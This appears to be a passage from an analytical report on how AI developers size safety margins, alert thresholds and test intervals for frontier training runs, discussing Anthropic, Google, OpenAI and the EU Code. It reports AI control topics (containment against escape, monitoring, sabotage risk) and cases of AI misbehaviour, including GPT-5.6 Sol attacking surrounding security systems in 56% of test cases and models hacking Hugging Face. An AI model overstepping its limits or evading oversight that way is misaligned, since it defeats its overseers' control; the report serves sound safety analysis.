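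A developer with a record of past forecasts can check for such correlations by seeing whether its misses tended to occur together. With only a few cases, it can't measure the correlation well, so it would be safer to assume a positive correlation than zero.

### Errors larger than a bell curve predicts

Very large errors may be more common in AI forecasting than they would be under a bell curve, as Todd's 62-point miss on FrontierMath suggests. Statisticians often represent this with Student's t-distribution, which looks like a bell curve in the middle but has heavier tails. The tails get heavier as a number called the degrees of freedom gets lower.

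The t-distribution is also the standard correction for a spread estimated from a small sample. Four past errors give three degrees of freedom, and the earlier section used four benchmarks to calculate the bias and spread of the 2025 forecasts. If a developer knows its spread only from a record that short, a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom represents the uncertainty better than a bell curve.

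With the same scale of 0.38, the exceedance probability for the original plan rises from 14% to 18%, a fairly small change. But the outermost 1% of this distribution begins 4.54 scale units from the center instead of 2.33, so the 1% margin becomes

$$4.54 \times 0.38 \approx 1.71$$

That is a factor of 52, which is more than the tested limit of 1.50, so no run qualifies. Even if the developer retrained a model of the present size and had no forecast error, uncertainty about later gains and the containment would require a margin of 1.28, and only 1.20 is available.

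| Assumption about the errors | Exceedance probability with a margin of 0.40 | Margin needed for 1% | Largest run, relative to the present model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, bell curve | 14% | 0.88 (7.6 times) | 2.1 times |
| Forecast and later gains correlated | 18% | 1.02 (10 times) | 1.5 times |
| All three correlated | 23% | 1.24 (17 times) | None |
| Independent, heavy tails | 18% | 1.71 (52 times) | None |

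Some of the increase to 1.71 comes from the t-distribution's greater overall spread rather than the shape of its tails. With three degrees of freedom, its standard deviation is 1.7 times its scale. If the developer knew that the true standard deviation was 0.38, heavy tails alone would raise the 1% margin only from 0.88 to 0.99. The 1% margin is so wide mostly because four past errors are too few to determine the spread.

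A longer record would therefore make the margin much smaller. With ten past errors, the 1% margin falls to 1.06, and with 20 it falls to 0.96, which would allow a run with 1.7 times the present effective compute. Developers thus have a practical reason to pool their forecasting records.

Neither distribution accounts for the chance that a safeguard isn't running. While Anthropic's bioweapons filters were off, for example, a wider margin would have made no difference. If there is a 2% chance that a safeguard is off when the developer needs it, no margin can reduce the chance of an inadequately protected model below 2%. The developer has to address this risk separately, such as by checking regularly that the safeguard is on.

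### Deriving the acceptable probability from a risk limit

The 1% in the example was arbitrary. To justify such a figure, a developer can start from the amount of harm it is willing to risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies first decide what probability of a given harm they will accept, then model how AI could lead to that harm, and use the result to help set their capability thresholds. A developer can use the same method to set a margin.

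Let $r$ be the highest acceptable probability that a training run leads to a catastrophe, and $h$ the probability of a catastrophe if the model exceeds the tested limit. If a model below the limit poses no such danger, the acceptable exceedance probability is

$$p = \frac{r}{h}$$

For example, the developer might define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, as laws in California and New York do. If the developer accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance that a run leads to a catastrophe, and thinks a model that exceeded the limit would have a 1% chance ($h$) of causing one, the acceptable probability of exceeding the limit is 1%. If $h$ is 10% instead, the acceptable probability falls to 0.1%. The bell-curve margin then rises to 1.17, and the new model can have only 1.08 times the present effective compute.

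The value of $h$ is hard to estimate because a model that could escape may not try, and a stolen model does harm only if the thief wants to use it that way. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) similarly criticizes capability thresholds for mostly capturing whether harm is possible and often neglecting outside factors such as who might attack.

The margin isn't very sensitive to $h$ if the errors follow a bell curve. Tenfold uncertainty about $h$ might put the acceptable probability anywhere from 0.3% to 3%, which corresponds to margins from 1.04 to 0.71 orders of magnitude. That range is much smaller than the difference between the margins given by a bell curve and a t-distribution at 1%.

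Setting the limit $r$ means deciding how much risk society should tolerate, and other industries have set very different limits. Koessler and colleagues report that US aviation guidance allows failures that would prevent a safe landing at most once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators consider the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable probability ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country.

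Even 1 in a million would rule out a larger run in the example. With $h$ at 1%, the acceptable exceedance probability would be 1 in 10,000, so the margin would have to be at least 1.40. At 1 in 100 billion, the calculation would depend entirely on a part of the curve where the developer has no data.

A developer also has to specify what the limit covers. US regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million for each of three dangers during a rocket launch, then replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which kept the total about the same. If an AI developer accepts a 1% exceedance probability for each of four independent safeguards, the model has a nearly 4% chance of exceeding at least one of their limits. With two such runs a year, the yearly chance is almost 8%.

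Koessler and colleagues argue that the margin should be larger for more severe and irreversible harms. Dutch nuclear rules lower the acceptable probability a hundredfold when the number of deaths rises tenfold. A developer that followed this rule and accepted a 1% exceedance probability for one kind of harm would accept only 0.01% for a kind ten times as deadly.

Koessler and colleagues suggest using risk limits alongside other considerations, such as expert judgment and backup layers of protection, because estimates of AI risk are too unreliable for the limits to determine decisions on their own yet. They also think regulators should ideally set the limits, since most of the harm would fall on people outside the company.

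### Deriving it from costs

A developer can instead compare the harm from too wide a margin with the harm from one that is too narrow. Let $k_e$ be the harm, such as delay and unnecessary security work, from each order of magnitude of excess margin, and $k_s$ the harm from each order of magnitude by which the model exceeds the limit.

Suppose the developer widens the margin by a tiny amount $d$. If the model stays below the limit, which has a probability of $1 - p$, the extra width was unnecessary and costs $k_e d$. If the model exceeds the limit, the extra width reduces the shortfall and saves $k_s d$. Widening the margin is worthwhile as long as the expected saving is greater than the expected cost, so the developer should stop when

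$$p\,k_s = (1-p)\,k_e \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{k_e}{k_e + k_s}$$

If a shortfall is 99 times as bad as an excess of the same size, the acceptable exceedance probability is 1/(1 + 99) = 1%. Shops use the same rule to decide how much stock to order when they don't know how many customers will come. This reasoning also underlies the capability boundary that Zhang and colleagues fitted.

The formula can also be used to work out how much worse a decision treats a shortfall than an excess. A developer that keeps the original plan, with its 14% exceedance probability, is acting as if a shortfall were only about six times as bad as an excess of the same size. That ratio would be hard to defend if the shortfall could let a model escape.

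The formula assumes that costs grow in proportion to the error, which is reasonable for delay but doubtful for a catastrophe. A model that exceeds the limit by 0.1 might do as much damage as one that exceeds it by 0.5. If every exceedance has the same cost $K$, and each order of magnitude of margin costs $c$, the developer should choose the margin that minimizes

$$c\,m + K\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{s}\right)$$

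With $K$ equal to 100 times $c$ and the example's spread of 0.38, the best margin is 1.15 and the exceedance probability is about 0.1%. Under the other assumption, a ratio of about 100 to 1 gives a probability of 1%, so the developer has to decide which kind of harm it is trying to prevent before it compares costs.

The result also depends on whose losses the calculation includes. The company bears the losses from a delay, but other people would suffer much of the harm from a stolen or escaped model, so a developer that counted only its own losses would accept too high a probability. The risk-limit method handles this problem better, at least if someone outside the company sets the limit.

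### The objection that the precision is false

A critic could reasonably say that a figure like 14% looks like a measurement when it is mostly judgment. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies can exploit the uncertainty in risk estimates to get the result they want, with "an added veneer of plausibility". In the worked example, the developer could lower the exceedance probability from 14% to 8% by reducing each of its three standard deviations by a quarter, and nobody could prove the smaller values wrong.

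The harm is hard to quantify for the same reason. Anterola and colleagues estimate the extra harm from AI-assisted hacking by multiplying the number of attacks, the chance that each succeeds and the damage per success. They describe their parameter values as illustrative assumptions. They use an estimate of $500 billion for yearly cybercrime damage worldwide, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, but losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were $16.6 billion. They conclude that there is too little evidence to support any number for biological weapons.

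The best reply is that a fixed safety factor depends on the same assumptions without stating them. Suppose a developer adopts a sixfold margin, the size of Anthropic's original buffer, which is 0.78 orders of magnitude. With a total spread of 0.38, the exceedance probability is about 2%, but with a spread of 0.6 it is almost 10%. A developer that always uses six is in effect assuming that every run is equally uncertain. Koessler and colleagues similarly point out that companies already decide implicitly how much risk is acceptable whenever they develop or release a model.

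This reply doesn't make a 1% claim trustworthy. In the example, replacing the bell curve with a t-distribution changed the largest acceptable run from 2.1 times the present effective compute to none, and no developer has enough past forecasts to know which distribution is right. But under all four assumptions in the table, the original plan has an exceedance probability of 14% to 23%, so it clearly fails a 1% standard. A developer can therefore reject the 6.3-fold run with some confidence, even though it can't say whether a twofold run would be acceptable.

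A developer should therefore report the inputs and the results under several assumptions instead of a single percentage. The justification that the EU Code requires would be a good place to report them, and regulators could then ask why the developer used a standard deviation of 0.20 and not 0.30.

Calculating the margin gives a company more room to adjust the answer than a fixed factor would. To limit this, the company could record the acceptable probability and all the inputs before it knows how large a run they would permit. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors to estimate different steps of a risk. Here, the security team could estimate the tested limit while forecasters who don't know that figure estimate the scale-up. The company could also set a fixed minimum margin that applies however optimistic the inputs are.

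## Checking capability during training

A margin set before a training run must cover forecast error for the whole run. If the developer tests the model partway through, a measurement replaces part of the forecast, and the margin only has to cover the rest of the run. In the worked example, keeping the chance of passing the tested limit to 1% required a margin of 0.88 orders of magnitude, which allowed a run with 2.1 times the present model's effective compute. Suppose a test late in the run cuts the standard deviation of the forecast from 0.25 to 0.10. The total standard deviation then falls from 0.38 to 0.30 and the margin to 0.70, so the developer can train to 3.2 times the present effective compute.

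More tests of the model can't reduce the margin much further, because they don't reduce the uncertainty about the containment or about later gains. Even a perfect forecast would leave a margin of 0.66. The smaller margin is also safe only if the developer is willing to end training earlier than planned when a test shows that the model is ahead of the forecast.

### How large the safety buffer has to be

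The worst possible timing determines the minimum size of the safety buffer, which is the gap between the alert threshold and the capability threshold. Let $B$ be the buffer, $I$ the most a model can improve between two tests, $W$ its improvement while staff wait for the results, and $E$ the amount by which the test results underestimate the model's capability, all in orders of magnitude of effective compute.

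At one test, the model scores just below the alert threshold, so training continues. Because the test reads too low, the model is really $E$ above the alert threshold. By the next test it has gained another $I$, and by the time the results arrive it has gained $W$ as well. To catch it before it reaches the capability threshold, the developer needs

$$B > I + W + E$$

If the quantities are expressed as factors instead of orders of magnitude, they multiply. Suppose a developer tests at every doubling of effective compute, lets effective compute grow another 25% while waiting for results, and uses tests that read too low by a factor of 2. It then needs a buffer greater than a factor of $2 \times 1.25 \times 2 = 5$. The developer can reduce $W$ to zero by pausing the run during tests, but this leaves expensive hardware idle.

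### Tests at every fourfold rise and a sixfold buffer

In 2023 Anthropic planned tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute. It set a sixfold buffer, larger than the interval between tests, so that training could continue during the tests. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the alert threshold at one test and has reached four times that threshold by the next. That leaves a factor of $6/4 = 1.5$ to cover both test error and the training that continues during the tests.

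At a constant rate of computation, this remainder lasts two-thirds as long as the interval before it. If the run had used an amount $C$ of compute at the first test, it needs another $3C$ to reach $4C$, and then $2C$ to reach $6C$. The table shows the timing for a run that is just below the alert threshold on day 15, assuming that effective compute rises in proportion to the computation used. If the tests are accurate, the model reaches the capability threshold on day 90.

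| Interval between tests | Next test | Time left if tests are accurate | Time left if tests read 1.5 times too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Day 30 | 60 days | 30 days |
| 3 times | Day 45 | 45 days | 15 days |
| 4 times | Day 60 | 30 days | None |
| 6 times | Day 90 | None | 30 days too late |

With Anthropic's testing interval, a test error equivalent to more than a 1.5-fold difference in training compute uses up the whole buffer, even if training stops on the day of the second test. Errors of that size are easy to make. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It thought a substantial underestimate was unlikely. But Davidson and colleagues had estimated that, on the tasks where it helped most, step-by-step reasoning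 could improve performance as much as a more than ninefold increase in training compute, which is more than the entire buffer.

Anthropic suggested in 2023 that more dangerous models might need tests at every doubling. In the example, that would leave 60 days instead of 30 but would require about twice as many tests.

### Choosing the score that sets off the alert

The developer has to convert the sixfold buffer in effective compute into a test score. Suppose the capability threshold is a 50% success rate on a set of hacking tasks, and earlier models fit the direct formula for forecasting scores from compute, with an exponent of 0.3. A model with a sixth of the effective compute should then succeed 31% of the time, so the developer sets the alert at that score.

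If the exponent is 0.6 in this range, the same alert gives a buffer of only 2.4 times. A model could score just under 31% at one test and, after a fourfold rise, be 1.6 times past the capability threshold at the next. The developer can estimate the exponent from earlier models, but it can't confirm the buffer's size until some model has crossed the threshold. This is the main reason to be wary of a fixed buffer for skills that may appear suddenly.

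Chance adds to the error. On the original curve, a model with a true success rate of 35% is already 1.5 times above the alert, but on a test of 100 tasks it has about a one in six chance of scoring below 31%. With 400 tasks, the chance falls to about 4%.

In a 2024 review, Anthropic found that the tests in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer. It had relied instead on observation and rough predictions. Anthropic considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later.

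A developer can also base the alert on an easier skill instead of a lower score. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic planned to rule out dangerous levels of research automation by showing that a model could not yet do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. A developer can test for the easier skill long before a model can automate research. But nobody knows how much effective compute separates the easier skill from research automation, so the size of the buffer is unknown.

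### Google's movable alert thresholds

Google's first framework, from 2024, made the buffer the same size as the interval between tests. Google aimed to test its models at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. It would design the tests so that it was confident a model would pass them before coming within one such interval of a critical capability level (Google's name for a capability threshold). In the worst case, a model would reach the critical level just as the next test was due. Google's confidence may allow for some test error, but the buffer leaves no time to wait for results, so the scheme works only if training stops during the tests.

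In February 2025 Google dropped both numbers and introduced the term "alert threshold", which it defined as a level that flags when a model may reach a critical level before the next round of tests. Google may test more often or move the alert threshold if progress becomes too fast for the buffer. Both responses follow from the rule that when $I$ grows, the developer has to shorten the interval or lengthen the buffer. Google doesn't specify how fast progress has to be before it makes either change.

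Under the 2026 version, Google may also update an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if the model still seems far from the critical level. That is reasonable if the alert came too early, but Google would be deciding whether it had while wanting to continue with the model that triggered it. To judge the decision, an outsider would need to know the old threshold, the new one and the evidence for the change.

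According to *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*, a summary by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' documents, Google disclosed that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached Google's alert threshold for hacking. Once a model reaches a threshold, that threshold can't give new warning about more capable successors, so the developer has to set a second, higher one or run the full assessment on each successor.

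In April 2026 Google added Tracked Capability Levels, which lie below the critical levels. In an update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Flynn, King and Dragan describe them as a way to spot less extreme risks sooner. One of the two levels so far covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks that could do "significant but not severe harm". The other covers models with enough stealth and situational awareness that Google can't rule out that they could significantly undermine human control.

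*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research organization GovAI, explains that an alert threshold is an early sign that a model may be approaching a critical level, while a tracked level is a substantive capability threshold. When a model reaches a tracked level, Google has to decide whether the risk at that level is acceptable and apply safeguards in proportion to it.

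Tracked levels therefore bring some safeguards forward, but they are hard to use as a buffer. The commentary points out that Google doesn't explain what separates significant harm from severe harm in practice, so nobody can calculate the distance between the two weapons levels. The stealth level is on a different scale from the critical levels in its category, which concern automated AI research, so a model could pass either one first. The commentary also calls the definition of the stealth level "notably vague" and considers it arguably the most important one to get right.

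### Which numbers are still in force

Neither the fourfold interval nor the sixfold buffer is still in force. Anthropic kept the fourfold interval in its 2025 policy but counted it from the last full assessment. It first ran a simpler check of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one fully assessed, which meant a fourfold rise in effective compute on automated tests in risky subjects. A separate trigger covered six months of better elicitation. The full assessment and the resulting decision were ideally to take about a month.

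This policy had no fixed buffer, but it let the officer in charge of the policy limit training to less than a fourfold rise if a model was just below a threshold. The buffer rule gives the size of that limit. If a model tests at a distance $d$ below the threshold, the next test has to come before it has gained

$$I = d - W - E$$

If a model appears to be four times below the threshold, the waiting allowance is 1.25 times, and the test error is 2 times, the next test is due after a rise of only $4/(1.25 \times 2) = 1.6$ times. A model far below the threshold can go much longer between tests. A variable interval uses tests more efficiently than a fixed one, but it depends on a good estimate of $d$.

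| Rules | Tests tied to compute | Tests or reports tied to time | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Every 4 times | Every 3 months | No |
| Google, 2024 | Every 6 times | Every 3 months of fine-tuning progress | No |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4 times since the last full assessment | After 6 months of better elicitation | No |
| Google, April 2026 | No fixed interval | No fixed interval | Yes |
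| Anthropic, July 2026 | No fixed interval | Risk report every 3 to 6 months | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | Developer chooses | Developer chooses; updated report at least every 6 months for its most capable models, with exceptions | Yes |

Anthropic's remaining intervals are for reports. Under the July 2026 policy, Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than any it has already analyzed. These rules apply to models in use, so they don't require testing a model that is still training. A calendar interval also doesn't limit $I$. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it grows threefold in six months, but a single large run could raise it tenfold in that time.

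The EU Code comes closest to requiring tests during training. The European Commission's chapter on safety and security requires developers that sign the Code to choose and justify "trigger points" for quick tests throughout a model's life. The Code suggests defining them by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute or what the model can do in its environment, such as the tools it can use. The quick tests can be automated and don't have to meet the standards for a full evaluation, but their results can lead to one.

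The list is useful because several items on it can raise capability without any training. For example, a developer that tested only at multiples of training compute would miss the gain from a higher token limit, which was large in AISI's hacking tests. But the Code doesn't specify how far apart the trigger points should be, so a developer could comply with intervals that are too long for its buffer. Regulators could use the buffer rule to check the justification by asking how much a model could improve between trigger points.

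### Testing a model that is not finished

A checkpoint can score low for reasons other than missing post-training. Anthropic also warned in 2023 that performance may not rise in step with compute during a run. One reason is that developers usually make the training updates smaller toward the end, which can lower the loss faster than the extra compute alone would.

A developer can use its previous model to estimate how much capability checkpoint tests miss because post-training is incomplete. Suppose full post-training of that model was worth four times the effective compute, compared with the quick fine-tuning that testers give a checkpoint. If the developer tests the next model's checkpoints the same way, it has to count that factor of four as test error, and Anthropic's 2023 numbers left room for a factor of only 1.5. The next model's gain may be even larger, since larger models can benefit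 more from reinforcement learning.

Anthropic considered making the tasks easier to allow for the model being unfinished, and fully fine-tuning checkpoints when the danger was high. Full fine-tuning reduces $E$ but takes time, which increases $W$ unless the main run pauses. The pause is probably worth it for a containment test, where an error could cause serious harm.

Google avoids part of the problem by checking later versions of a model at the end of a post-training run, when it can measure a finished version. By then, however, all the gains from the run have already occurred. Google looks at each version's size and general benchmark scores, among other things, and may run light versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities to confirm that the model is still below its thresholds. Google says it also manages risk throughout development as appropriate, but it doesn't specify when it tests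 during a run.

### Slow tests and fast reinforcement learning

Thorough tests take weeks, and rushing them makes them less accurate. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline because its staff had used the time to improve elicitation. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The longer interval reduces $E$ but increases $I$. If better methods produce a threefold gain a year, a figure Anthropic has used as an illustration, they produce a 1.3-fold gain in three months and a 1.7-fold gain in six. The longer interval therefore helps only if the extra care reduces the test error by a factor of more than about 1.3.

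Testing in stages can save time. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed testers to start with a simple multiple-choice test and run a thorough one only on models that did well. This works if a model can't have the dangerous skill without passing the simple test. A knowledge test may be a suitable first stage for biology, but it would be a poor one for hacking, where a model might know little theory and still break into a system by trial and error.

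Reinforcement learning can raise capability a great deal with little compute. A developer that tested at every fourfold rise in raw compute would have run no test during early reasoning training, even though Epoch AI estimated that this training produced a tenfold gain, which is more than a sixfold buffer would cover. Effective compute can include such gains in principle, but the developer has to test the model to measure them.

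The developer should therefore count reinforcement learning compute separately. If scores rise as steadily as they did in the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, tests at each doubling of that compute should be about equally far apart in capability. In a 32-day run that uses compute at a constant rate, this means testing on days 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. Three of the six tests come in the first four days, so those would have to be quick and automated. A new set of training tasks could disrupt the steady gains partway through the run.

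### What a cheap continuous measure can replace

Between full tests, a developer can follow a measure that takes very little compute to update, such as loss or the score on a small automated benchmark. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining with a weighted mix of data on subjects such as coding and science, though it called the best method an open research question.

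A developer can use such a measure to time the full tests. If a run improves faster than planned, the developer notices within days and can bring the next test forward, which keeps $I$ at the chosen value. Anthropic also planned to use the measure to compare a model in training with an earlier one that had already required stronger security. This is easier than predicting danger from the measure alone, because the developer only has to tell whether the new model has caught up with the earlier one.

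More ambitiously, the developer can use loss itself as the alert. It plots earlier models' hacking scores against their loss, finds the loss at which a model should reach the alert threshold, and runs a full test as soon as the new model gets there. The buffer then has to cover almost no growth between tests, but it does have to cover the error in predicting hacking ability from loss. With tests at every fourfold rise, a factor of 1.4 for waiting and a factor of 2 for test error, the buffer has to be about 11 times (4 × 1.4 × 2). If the prediction is accurate to within a factor of 1.6, that factor replaces the 4, and the buffer falls to about 4.5 times. The change is worthwhile only if the prediction error is smaller than the growth between tests.

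A measure that takes little compute doesn't shorten the wait for the full test, and an alert based on earlier hacking scores will come too late if those scores were too low. If loss is the measure, it also doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, can be misleading when the training data change, and may not change at all when a skill appears suddenly.

For research automation, Google may also use evidence of how much AI is speeding up its own research. It reasons that outsiders are unlikely to put much more effort into automating research than it does, so its everyday use of a model should already bring out most of the model's skill. That greatly reduces the usual worry about elicitation. But the evidence appears only once researchers are using the model, which is too late to decide how to contain it during training.

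A developer that relies on any of these measures should still set a maximum interval between full tests and keep to it even when the measure has barely changed.

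## Deciding what to do when the margin is used up or cannot be shown

A developer can run out of safety margin before training starts, if its calculations leave too little room for the model it wants, or during training, if a test shows that the model is more capable than forecast. Tests may also be inconclusive, leaving the remaining margin unknown. In each case, the developer has to change the safeguards, the training run or how it uses the model, or else accept the risk.

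The earlier worked example shows roughly what each choice achieves. The developer wanted to train with 6.3 times its current model's effective compute. That run had a 14% chance of exceeding the tested limit, and the developer would accept only 1%.

| Choice | Result in the example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen the containment | The full 6.3-fold run, once tests show that the containment holds against three times the effective compute | Months of work before the run can start |
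| Shrink the run | A 2.1-fold run | A weaker model |
| Restrict internal use | A 4.2-fold run | Slower research |
| Treat the model as over the threshold | Stronger safeguards now, if the developer has them | The safeguards may turn out to be unnecessary |
| Proceed anyway | The full run, with a 14% exceedance probability | Danger, much of it to people outside the company |

The figure for restricted use assumes that limiting the model's tools, tokens and number of copies cuts its expected later gains from 0.30 to 0.10 orders of magnitude and halves their standard deviation. The margin needed for a 1% chance then falls from 0.88 to 0.78, leaving 1.50 − 0.10 − 0.78 = 0.62 for the scale-up. These limits help with containment but not with theft.

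Pausing isn't in the table because it adds no margin by itself. It helps only if the developer uses the time to strengthen the containment, test it or improve the forecast. Meanwhile, expensive hardware may sit idle and competitors may catch up. If competitors' effective compute grows ninefold a year, a developer that pauses loses about 0.04 orders of magnitude relative to them in two weeks, 0.11 in six weeks and 0.48 in six months.

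### Anthropic's 2023 plan for a pause

Anthropic's first policy had a detailed plan for a model that reached the alert threshold. If the stronger containment was ready, staff would activate it and continue training. If not, they would stop the run and investigate how dangerous the model was. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* calls the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

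If Anthropic found that the alert had come too early and the model was still far from the threshold, it would write new tests, update the policy and resume training. If the model was close, training would stay paused until the company had defined the next safety level and put its containment measures in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, staff would immediately lock down access to the weights. The chief executive and the head of information security would then meet with others to decide whether to delete the weights.

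Deletion is drastic, but it is the only step that fully removes the danger of theft. It may also set the developer back less than it seems to, because training can restart from a checkpoint saved before the overshoot. If the developer tests the model each time compute grows fourfold, and the last safe checkpoint is from the previous test, it loses about three-quarters of the compute used so far. It would still have to keep the stronger model's capabilities from reappearing when it resumed training.

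Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. This makes the commitment more credible, since a company that needs its next model to pay its bills will find it hard to stop. The plan's weakest point was that Anthropic itself decided whether an alert had come too early. Its board had to approve policy changes, which made an inconvenient result harder to explain away, but nobody outside the company had to agree.

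### Treating an uncertain model as over the threshold

The 2023 plan depended on a test giving a clear warning. By 2025, Anthropic instead had to show that a model was unlikely to reach the threshold, barring surprising advances in widely available ways of improving it. If it couldn't show this, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold. Anthropic expected there might be a long period when it could neither show that models were close to a threshold nor rule out the risk.

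Under the 2025 rule, an inconclusive test result leads to stronger safeguards, which gives the developer a reason to improve its tests. The earlier plan allowed a developer to keep training after such a result, as long as the score stayed below the alert.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had not established that the model could do this. The safeguards included automatic filters for weapons-related content and security meant to stop most criminals, terrorists and corporate spies from stealing the model's weights. Anthropic expected the security standard to require roughly 5–10% of its employees to work on security or related tasks.

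The later evidence was no clearer. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that stronger models come out before they finish. Waiting for proof would therefore have meant releasing several generations of models without the stronger safeguards. Anthropic considered the burden of ASL-3 reasonable, so the precaution looks like a good decision even if Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold.

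In the same month, however, Anthropic had made the security standard easier to meet by exempting itself from protecting the weights against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with access to the systems that process them. Anthropic argued that the main danger was large numbers of people getting unguarded access, which was more likely to come from a trick that defeated the filters than from theft. That argument is plausible when the danger is weapons advice. But if a company can narrow a standard just before having to meet it, the company can use up its margin without appearing to.

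The rule also works only if the developer has built the next level of safeguards. Treating Claude Opus 4 as over one threshold was useful because Anthropic had built the ASL-3 safeguards and could check that the model was still well below the next threshold. But it had not specified the ASL-4 safeguards, and a developer with no stronger safeguards to apply can't solve the problem by classifying its model cautiously.

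If the required safeguards weren't ready, the 2025 policy allowed temporary substitutes that gave the same assurance. For example, Anthropic could store the weights on an isolated network or use a weaker model to answer questions about the dangerous subject. If no substitute was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or delete the weights, depending on which safeguard was missing. It would also pause any training run that reached the same capability until the security was ready.

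In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. But it admitted that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still took the precaution of publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for models clearly stronger than Claude Opus 4.5. The 2025 rule never specified how much doubt was enough to count a model as over the threshold.

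### OpenAI slows down Astra

OpenAI faced the same uncertainty in August 2026, but about Astra, a model it was still developing. Its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level for hacking. It had come to that conclusion the night before, based on tests from the previous few days.

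The table shows what OpenAI stopped, added and resumed over the next few weeks.

| Date | Slowed or stopped | Added | Resumed or planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 7 | Work with Astra that didn't meet the new security rules | Isolated test environments, limits on network and tool access, monitoring of all agents using Astra | |
| August 18 | A large reinforcement learning run and many smaller jobs, still on hold | Tighter isolation, continuous security testing | Some training and testing under the new rules |
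| August 28 | Some small experimental runs, still on hold | New safety and security requirements for the large run | The large run restarted |
| September 1 | Public access to the most advanced hacking skills | Stronger refusals, extra limits on high-risk accounts | Release "soon" |

After other OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face in July, the company had also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, so it is hard to tell how much of the slowdown came from the Critical threshold. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests the slowdown may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

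More testing confirmed the concern. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code on web pages. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found and used two unreported flaws. In work led by human experts, it broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. Astra became the first model OpenAI rated Critical.

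OpenAI was right to act before it was sure. But if Astra was already at the Critical level on August 7, OpenAI had developed it at least partly without the safeguards required at that level, and the tests detected the overshoot only after it had happened. A threshold that applies during development needs an alert well below it, or a forecast good enough for work on the safeguards to start earlier.

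OpenAI used the delay partly to test its safeguards on smaller training runs. This can reveal flaws in the equipment and the monitoring, but smaller runs may not produce a model as strong as the one the safeguards have to contain. OpenAI did not publish the highest capability level at which it had shown that the safeguards worked. The EU Code did not require it to, because the Code requires a margin but not a numerical one.

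OpenAI's new monitoring system illustrates the remaining uncertainty. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious kind of alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. An hour may be enough to interrupt a long attack on a company network, but a model could do a lot of damage in less time if it already knew of a flaw it could exploit. For the public version, OpenAI planned for the system to stop potentially unauthorized activity automatically.

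OpenAI also reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But someone who keeps trying could still get past the refusals. If attempts were independent, at least one in a series of ten would succeed 59% of the time, so the filters and account checks behind the refusals have to stop much of the misuse.

In another test, the models had very hard hacking tasks but could attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of cases and Astra in none. This is encouraging evidence that Astra stays within its limits, though a model that recognized the trap would also have made no attempts.

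The safeguards made Astra less useful. OpenAI warned that its checks might slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. It planned to give advanced hacking features to a small group of testers first. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the limits would also prevent some organizations from finding and fixing their own weaknesses while AI-assisted attacks were increasing.

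### Anthropic stops promising to meet the standard alone

Anthropic moved away from fixed requirements in version 3 of its policy, from February 2026. It replaced its future safety levels with risk reports, in which it assesses whether the danger from its models is acceptable. It also separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and it no longer promised to meet the industry-wide standard alone.

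Its main reason was competition. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others trained models without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

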